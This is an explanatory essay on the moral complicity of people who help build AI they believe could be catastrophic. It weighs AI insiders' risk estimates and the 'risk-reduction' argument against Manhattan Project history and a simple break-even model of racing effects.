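# Moral complicity in building technology its makers believe could be catastrophic

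## The question and the people who face it

People are complicit in a wrong or harm when they are morally responsible for it because they contributed to what others did. A textbook example is the getaway driver who helps bank robbers. A less familiar case is people who build a technology they think has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe, and say they do so because their taking part makes catastrophe less likely. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Nuclear physicists and virologists have been in this position. Today the main group in it works for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

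### What the makers say they believe

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company, and his post appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared recursive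 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on AI oversight, joined the same exchange in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no figures to support the remark about seniority, which is the impression of an insider well placed to form one.

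Some company leaders had given numbers earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Washington on 17 September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of their going really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent and Elon Musk's figure as up to 20 percent. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. Others will not give a figure. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) in August that the risk was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined in July to give a number and said that AI probably would not kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't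 Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Meta's leadership rarely addresses extreme risks at all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different events. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei's is for a very bad outcome with no date attached. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given 10 to 20 percent for extinction within three decades. The figures also aren't based on anything like the failure records that engineers keep for aircraft. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. This uncertainty matters less for the moral question than one might expect.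 Almost nobody would board a plane with a 2 percent chance of crashing, let alone 25 percent, so a person who thinks the true figure lies between the two faces much the same decision across the whole range.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even if that hurts the company. The sources are anonymous,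 and Mills gives no figure for "many". Still, these employees were judging models their companies were already running, whereas Hubinger was making a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

### The argument for building anyway

Why go on, then? Marks named two causes: commercial incentives, and a belief among developers that they are racing against less responsible rivals who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. The commercial incentives explain the conduct without justifying it. The belief about rivals is the core of the risk-reduction justification, the claim that one may help to build a dangerous technology because one's taking part makes catastrophe less likely. Set out in steps, it runs:

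1. The technology is coming, whether or not we build it.
2. Who builds it affects how likely catastrophe is.
3. We would build it more safely than those who would build it in our place.
4. So we should build it.

People at the leading companies have defended each premise. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage through powerful AI inevitable and argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, supports the second premise in *An Alien Mind*. He recalls that from about 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned for, because it believed it could not otherwise stay at the frontier and influence what advanced AI does to the world. The third premise is close to being Anthropic's founding idea. Its founders left OpenAI arguing that their own approach was more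 responsible, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recount for CNN, and Coxon described the same theory as still in force there when he left. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, summarizes the theory as holding that no rival will act as responsibly as Anthropic, which therefore has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Any developer can believe this about itself, but they cannot all be the safest.

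The conclusion does not yet follow from the premises. Premise 3 compares one builder with another, but a person or organisation deciding whether to take part has to compare what will happen if they do with the counterfactual, which is what would happen if they did not. A careful company can build safer models than its rivals and still leave the world worse off if its arrival makes the others hurry or take less care. The four lines above leave out this added risk, called the racing effect. They also leave out the moral premise that lowering the risk of catastrophe is enough to make building right. Anyone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better result will want a defence of that premise. Finally, the conclusion is that one "should" build, but most builders need only show that they *may* build to answer the charge of complicity.

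The makers' own statements cast doubt on Premise 1. "We need to slow down," Amodei said in an interview in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, broadcast on 13 September 2026. A week earlier, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. If the builders can slow the technology down, its pace depends partly on them, whether or not its eventual arrival does. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about whether the technology comes than about when.

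Pachocki also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need premise 3. He thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, both to secure infrastructure and to protect against dangerous AI from elsewhere. Someone who reasons this way has to believe that their company's models will protect people more than they endanger them, but not that the company is more careful than its rivals. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

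### Four courses open to a person

Someone who accepts that the danger is real can do work that advances the technology, do it only on certain conditions, decline to do it, or oppose the technology by seeking a halt or limits that apply to everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

People who do safety research may still be taking part in building the technology, because one project can be both safety research, which is meant to make AI models safer, and capabilities research, which makes them more able. Marks does safety research and writes that he does it in the hope of making extinction-level outcomes less likely. But progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI, according to Pachocki. One of his examples is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which researchers value as a way of steering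 models and which was also key to making the first AI assistants.

The conditions people set on their own work deserve the same scrutiny. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including Marks, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Signing such a letter is a request to other people, and it becomes a condition on the signer's own work only if the signer has also decided what to do if others refuse. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, gives a small-scale example of such conditions. Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software for reading, wrote the essay to work out what he owed the world as an inventor. He concluded that he would not feel comfortable working on AI capabilities directly. He would build no AI application likely to displace many jobs until social safety nets seemed set to become much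 stronger, or until regulation or new analysis eased his worry. He would also share no AI-based work in progress until he felt confident that its benefits cleared a high bar. He therefore abstained from capabilities work and did other AI work on terms he had written down beforehand, where others could hold him to them.

### Permissible, blameworthy, sincere

People arguing about the builders tend to conflate three questions: whether building the technology is permissible, whether the person who builds it deserves blame, and whether that person believes what they say about the risk.

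Whether a person is to blame depends not only on whether the act was permissible but also on what they knew, why they acted and how much pressure they were under. Suppose an engineer joins a developer after long inquiry, on good evidence that her team will lower the risk, and the evidence turns out to be misleading. Philosophers disagree about whether she acted impermissibly, because some tie permissibility to the facts and others to the evidence a person has, but hardly anyone would blame her much. Now suppose a colleague joins for the stock options and happens to make the models safer. We have no reason to wish he had stayed away, but he is still open to blame for ignoring the danger. Someone deciding whether to take a job mostly needs to know whether taking it is permissible, while someone judging a person who took one also needs to know whether that person is to blame.

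Sincerity does not always help the builder. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who announces a 10 percent chance of extinction has admitted knowing about the risk, and so cannot plead ignorance as a developer who had never considered it could. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport takes the Anthropic statements as sincere and condemns the company for that reason.

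Other critics doubt that the statements are sincere. They see talk of doom as marketing that makes the product sound powerful, raises valuations, and invites regulation that only the dominant companies could withstand. They could point to the timing of Hubinger's post, which came a few weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, at a valuation that could have reached $2 trillion.

The best reply to the marketing theory is that the belief predates the share sale and is held by many people outside the companies. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* adds that 48 percent of the 738 respondents saw at least a 10 percent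 chance of an extremely bad outcome. Few of them can have been thinking about Anthropic's share price. The content of the posts also fits poorly with the marketing theory, since a company trying to win customers would be unlikely to tell them "we have no plan for controlling this".

Two further pieces of evidence are weaker than they first appear. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to talk up, because he left after four months and employees had to stay six for their stock to vest. But he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In the prospectus it published for investors on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organisation share the concern (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also conceded that its models' capabilities may advance faster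 than its safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). But lawyers draft such passages, and they have good reason to list too many risks, because investors sue over the ones a company leaves out.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the researchers who have spoken are sincere. It is less clear for the chief executives, whose warnings are harder to separate from their interests, and a belief can be both honest and convenient. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a version of the objection that does not depend on sincerity. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She may well be right about the effect on public debate, but an employee who does believe the 10 percent figure still has to decide whether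 to keep working there. Even if every executive were insincere, the risk-reduction justification could still be sound for someone who honestly accepts its premises.

### The order of the tests

A careful person would first state their reason for taking part specifically enough that events could invalidate it. The classic test of this discipline is the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. The person would then estimate whether taking part lowers the risk after accounting for its effect on the race to build the technology, and ask whether anyone is excused because someone else would have built it. Physicists on both sides of the Cold War tested that excuse when they refused or joined work on the hydrogen bomb.

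Even if the estimate is favourable, the person must still test the moral premise missing from the numbered argument. They have to ask whether building counts as doing harm or only as allowing it, and how much each contributor answers for what others do. They also have to ask whether it matters that the builder foresees the harm without intending it, and whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Governments and scientists have had to weigh these questions in public over gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to prepare for pandemics. The person then has to ask how far to trust a judgment formed inside the organisation that pays them, and what they would owe to others if they stayed or if they left. Finally, those who judge the builders afterwards must decide how much the outcome should count.

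## Stating a reason for taking part that could fail: the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

A reason for taking part in dangerous work can fail only if it makes a definite claim about the world. "Somebody responsible has to do this" is so vague that almost no news could refute it. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project had a more definite reason, which was that Germany might be building an atomic bomb and they had to have one first. That reason failed when it was discovered, before they had finished a bomb, that Germany wasn't building one, but nearly all of them carried on.

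### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in 1938. According to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014), the German government had set up a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports by April 1939. American scientists later warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead.

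Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and spent months deciding whether he could work on one, as he recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989. He justified the work as deterrence, reasoning that Hitler would be less likely to use a bomb if his enemies had one too. In August he showed some rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in them. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said that he would not do such work himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat went to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory in Liverpool, and proposed that they begin work on a bomb.

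Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when the physicist Robert Wilson invited him to join a secret project to separate the isotopes of uranium. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that he refused and went back to his thesis for about three minutes. Then he started to pace, thinking about what would happen if Hitler got the bomb first. By four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was doing calculations for the project.

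People learned at different times that there was no German bomb. Rotblat said that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that intelligence reports showed the Germans were not working on one. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised that the date was so early, but Rotblat insisted on it. Firmer evidence came in November, eight months before the first American test, when the Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence unit, reached Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote that documents found there proved that Germany had no atomic weapons. Sherwin said that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, did not hear of this until much later. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that a group of project scientists in Chicago lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war.

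Many of those who kept working through the winter therefore had no proof that their reason had failed. But even someone who heard nothing until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 had almost ten weeks to reconsider before the first test on 16 July.

### One refusal and one departure

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who fled Berlin in 1938, had worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. She refused an invitation to work on the bomb, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, citing Ruth Sime's biography, dates it to 1943. The later date fits better with an offer to join Frisch at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943.

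Her refusal did not depend on what Germany was doing, so she had no condition to check and no reason to revisit her decision in 1944, while the work continued without her. The difficulty with such a refusal is that she would also have refused if Germany had been a year from building a bomb.

Rotblat's reason for taking part depended on Germany. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944, and in March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* describes his deep sense that this was the betrayal of an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. By 1989 he remembered Groves making the weaker claim that subduing the Soviets was one purpose of the project. Rotblat also talked to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between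 East and West. The size of the American effort also suggested that Germany was not close to building a bomb first, since Germany could hardly spare so much money and labour while losing a war.

Groves's remark in March changed Rotblat's view of what the project was for, but he stayed because Germany might still have been building a bomb. When Chadwick's news removed that possibility, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had made up conversations, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still ordered him to tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

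Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat wanted to end his own part in building the bomb, and he did, but because he had to keep quiet, his departure could not prompt his colleagues to ask whether they should stay. He moved into medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to reduce the nuclear danger, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

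Rotblat also asked why others who had feared a German bomb did not leave. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, drawn from conversations before he announced his departure and long afterwards. He didn't exempt himself from the criticism, and wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

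### A new reason, and no reason at all

Wilson did reconsider in public. Early in 1945, as a division head at Los Alamos, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but Wilson held the meeting anyway. About twenty people came and discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was almost won, as he recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982.

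Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they would organise the peace badly if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

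This was a serious argument, but it depended on the delegates knowing about the bomb before they finished the United Nations Charter. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the Charter on 26 June. Los Alamos tested its bomb three weeks later, and the world learned of the weapon from the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August. The new reason, at least in the form Oppenheimer gave it, had therefore also failed before there was anything to demonstrate. If the group had written down "we are continuing so that the delegates will know", someone might have noticed in June that it had failed. Wilson later called the meeting's conclusion a "rationalization".

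Feynman stayed without a new reason. In an interview that the BBC broadcast in 1981, he said that he had joined because of the danger from Germany and had then kept working towards success, as people do on any project. When Germany was defeated, it did not once occur to him to reconsider, which he called immoral. He blamed himself only for not thinking it over. If he had, he might have stayed for a reason he could defend.

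### Building the bomb and objecting to its use

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory's work, briefed them on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on atomic policy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing set off a flurry of activity that led to a report by a seven-member committee under the physicist James Franck.

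Franck and colleagues argued against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach it. They proposed that the United States instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It might then use the bomb against Japan with international and public approval, perhaps after an ultimatum. If agreement was impossible, they argued, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, so the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

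In their report, Franck and his colleagues were trying to prevent a particular use of the bomb, and the second half of their argument assumed that production would continue. They also expected to be asked why scientists who had started the weapon should hesitate to try it on the enemy. They answered that they had built it so fast because they feared Germany would get one and use it without scruple. A military censor inked out the next sentence. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb.

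Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee and one of the first people to press for an American bomb project, then drafted a petition to President Truman, which 70 project scientists signed in July. It gave the original reason for the project as defence against a German nuclear attack and stated that this danger had passed. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. It collected no signatures at Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer told Edward Teller, the physicist Szilard had asked to circulate it there, that scientists should leave the matter to Washington.

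The signers were not a fringe group. Farrington Daniels, who then headed the Chicago laboratory, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15 percent chose whatever military use would bring surrender with the fewest Allied lives lost. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Another 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers present, 11 percent wanted only a public demonstration, and 2 percent would have kept the bomb secret and out of combat. The poll shows that most of them wanted something other than what happened, but not that most opposed killing people with the bomb, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could have included an attack on a town.

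By then they had little to bargain with, because they had put no conditions on their work while the project still needed it, and other people controlled the decision about using the bomb. In the petition they only asked someone else to act, as the AI employees did in their letter of July 2026.

### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

Some of the physicists also had to consider whether their bomb might kill everyone at once. Teller raised the question with a small group of theorists at Berkeley in 1942. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so the heat of an atomic explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the worry to Compton, whose later account, retold in Nautilus, also describes a danger from the hydrogen in the oceans. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the calculations and found the nitrogen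 reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Fusion can spread through the atmosphere only if each newly heated region gains more energy from it than it loses through radiation. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague calculated this balance in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. They made the most dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain, and the losses still exceeded the gains. According to the abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce them. The three concluded that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. LA-602 dates from 1946, the year after the test, but Bethe maintained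 that the physicists had settled the matter before the test and that the possibility never entered his mind as he watched it.

Compton's threshold for stopping the project is the best-known part of the story but the least reliable, and it may never have existed. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. In the usual retelling, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever. He also said that Compton never saw the calculations. Those calculations compared energy gained with energy lost, which doesn't yield a probability, so it is hard to see where such a figure could have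 come from.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Whether or not he said it, the idea is useful because it sets a limit on risk that holds even if the enemy is winning the race. Fear of a German bomb was a reason to hurry, but the people who acted on it also needed a rule about which risks were too great to take. Bethe (1946) judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" against igniting air, water or earth, and expected future ones to be safe as well, but he sensibly insisted on a detailed new analysis before anyone tested an improved design.

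### Writing the condition down

The practice that would have helped Feynman is simple enough. Before starting, write down the condition that makes the work worth doing, the date on which you will check it, and what you will do if it no longer holds. A researcher joining a frontier AI developer might write:

> I am joining because this company holds back models that fail its safety tests, and its main rivals do not. I will check this every January and July. If the company has released a model that failed, I will stop capabilities research within a month, and resign if it will not give me other work.

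The date matters because people may not notice when a reason stops holding. Feynman's work changed little when Germany surrendered. It also helps to ask at the start who would tell you if the condition had failed. Rotblat heard early because he was close to Chadwick, who saw intelligence that most people at Los Alamos did not. An employee whose reason depends on facts that only executives know needs either a way to learn them or a different reason. Someone who waited for certainty about Germany would have waited until May 1945, and in other cases proof may never come, so the note should say how much evidence is enough.

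Good new reasons for taking part can arise after the original one fails. A physicist who joined to deter Hitler might have decided in 1945, after careful thought, that ending the war with Japan justified finishing the bomb. A written condition does not rule this out, but it obliges the person to decide again, as if they were being invited to join that day, and to ask whether they would accept for the new reason alone. Rotblat said that he would never have worked on the bomb for any reason except fear of the Germans, so he would not have accepted. A colleague who would have joined to shorten the Pacific war could consistently stay, though he would still have to show that this was a good enough reason to build such a weapon.

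### How far the comparison with AI goes

In August 2023 the physicist Michael Nielsen spoke before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many people who work on AI. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) says that AI workers who fear their own technology seem to be in a similar situation to the Manhattan Project scientists. He had recently met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When asked why they worked there, the person replied that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car". Nothing the person learned about the risk could undermine that reason. Nielsen found other people's justifications more carefully thought out, but all too often self-serving or self-deceiving.

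He also points out that people now defend the Manhattan Project with arguments that played little part in most participants' early thinking, such as the lives it saved or the inevitability of the bomb. He does not think conscience guarantees good judgment. It seems to him that Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union, were trying to do right and made a terrible mistake. He said he was not yet confident which choices to recommend about AI.

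There are good reasons to resist comparing AI development with the bomb project. A government at war commissioned the bomb as a weapon, and success meant being able to destroy a city. AI companies sell a commercial product that people use for ordinary work, and most of their staff would see a catastrophe as a failure of the project, so the ignition scare is a closer parallel than Hiroshima. But Bethe could answer Teller's question using well-tested physics and evidence from the stars, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a more capable system will stay under control.

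Unlike AI researchers, the atomic scientists also worked under military secrecy, in wartime, for a government that would decide how to use what they made. Rotblat had to lie about why he was leaving. AI researchers can resign and explain themselves in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, so they have less excuse for staying silent. Their employers decide what to build and, within the law, what to release, and profit from the result. AI researchers therefore can't follow Oppenheimer's advice to his colleagues to leave the decision to an elected president.

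The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. AI developers have many rivals, and a less responsible one can always appear. The reason "we must stay ahead of people who would do this worse" could therefore remain plausible for decades, whatever the company does. Anyone who joins for that reason needs to name the rival, say what that rival would do worse, and set a date for checking whether the reason still holds.

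## Estimating whether taking part lowers the risk

Someone who says their taking part makes catastrophe less likely is making a causal claim, so they ought to be able to attach rough numbers to it. The numbers will be guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the decision depends on.

### A break-even model

Suppose several developers are racing towards an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and whoever builds it first settles the outcome for everyone. A developer that considers itself more careful than the others is deciding whether to enter. Four quantities matter:

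- *q* is the chance that the careful developer gets there first.
- *s* is the risk of catastrophe if it does.
- *r* is the risk if a rival gets there first.
- *x* is the racing effect, which adds to the risk whoever wins.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *x*.

Entry therefore lowers the risk only if *x* is less than *q*(*r* − *s*), the developer's safety advantage multiplied by its chance of getting to use it.

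Suppose a developer has a one in four chance of winning (*q* = 0.25), its rivals would run a 25 percent risk (*r* = 0.25), and it would run a 15 percent risk (*s* = 0.15). Leaving the racing effect aside, its entry lowers the risk from 25 percent to 22.5 percent. The reduction is only a quarter of its ten-point safety advantage because a rival wins three times out of four. The break-even point is *x* = 0.025, so if its entry adds more than 2.5 percentage points of risk, the world is safer without it.

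If the developer has overrated itself and *s* is really 0.23, the break-even point falls to 0.005, or half a percentage point. With a racing effect of 1.5 points, the developer will calculate that taking part lowers the risk by one point when it actually raises the risk by one point. This mistake is easy to make even without the biases of working there, because people know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly by reputation.

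The figure for *s* should also reflect how the developer would behave if it fell behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company with a safety team and a board, but it is a reason not to base *s* on a safety policy the company wrote when it was comfortably ahead.

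The estimate of *r* is also easy to get wrong. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the AI landscape with and without the company he was joining, and feels worse about the world without it. He adds that anyone making this comparison must imagine what all the company's current staff would be doing instead. Some might be making its rivals safer. If they would have cut the rivals' risk from 25 to 24 percent, the risk without the careful developer is 24 percent, and the break-even point in the first example drops from 0.025 to 0.015.

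### Influence on rivals and lost time

A careful developer can also lower the risk when it loses, by making the winner safer. Carlsmith lists ways in which it might do so, such as setting good industry norms, publishing alignment research, demonstrating alarming behaviour in its models and arguing for the right regulation. Call the resulting reduction in the rivals' risk *m*. On the other side, the developer's own discoveries may bring dangerous AI sooner even if no rival reacts to its presence. Call the risk this adds *t*. Entry now lowers the risk only if

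*x* + *t* < *q*(*r* − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*m*.

If the developer's influence lowers its rivals' risk by two percentage points, the break-even point for *x* and *t* together rises from 0.025 to 0.040 in the first example and from 0.005 to 0.020 in the second. In the second example, where the developer is only slightly safer than its rivals, its influence therefore adds three times as much to the break-even point as its own carefulness does. But *m* should include only the influence that depends on building frontier models. People can argue for regulation without building anything, and can do some alignment research on models that other companies have released.

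An older essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, gives the optimistic case for both new terms. It argues that *m* is large because other companies find it much easier to copy a practice that already works somewhere than to invent one. It also argues that a careful company can keep its effect on the pace of AI small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals have released. The essay's author, who discloses being married to Anthropic's president, concedes that there is no failsafe way to judge whether a company's leaders deserve trust. The argument about pace also doesn't apply to a developer that releases the most capable model available.

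*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, safety researchers have less time to work with systems at each level of capability before more dangerous ones arrive. The economist Li Gan (2026) models the effect of delay in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In one illustrative case, development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and slowing down by a month cuts that chance by about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, a careful developer whose discoveries brought powerful AI forward by two months would cancel the whole 2.5-point benefit in the first example. But delay helps in Gan's model only because people learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, going slower would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

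An estimate using these terms must not count the same month twice. The added risk belongs in *x* if rivals speed up because a new competitor has arrived, and in *t* if everyone moves faster because they can use the newcomer's ideas.

### How large the racing effect might be

Leaving out *x* is the simplest way to get the estimate wrong. If *x* and *t* are both zero, entry lowers the risk whenever *s* is even slightly below *r*, so every developer that thinks it is a little safer than the rest will conclude that it should build.

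*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to model the effect. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its carefulness, and the highest score wins. If the winner's carefulness is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. The variable *e* measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

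Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that trims its carefulness slightly gains a better chance of winning, and that gain is larger when enmity is high and when skill counts for little. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which matters less to each team the more teams there are, because each is less likely to be the winner. The teams stop trimming when gain and cost balance, at a carefulness of µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formula gives:

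| Teams | Risk if skill counts for little (µ = 1) | Risk if skill counts for more (µ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |

A fourth team adds 8 points of risk in one column and none in the other, while a fifth adds 5 points in the first and 20 in the second. More teams can even lower the risk. When each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins if there are many teams and the outcome depends heavily on skill.

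All the teams in the model want the same things and choose their precautions in the same way, so none of them represents the careful developer. The model can therefore suggest how *x* behaves, but it has no bearing on *r* − *s*. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot watch what its rivals do and respond. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would let enmity differ between teams and let events unfold over time.

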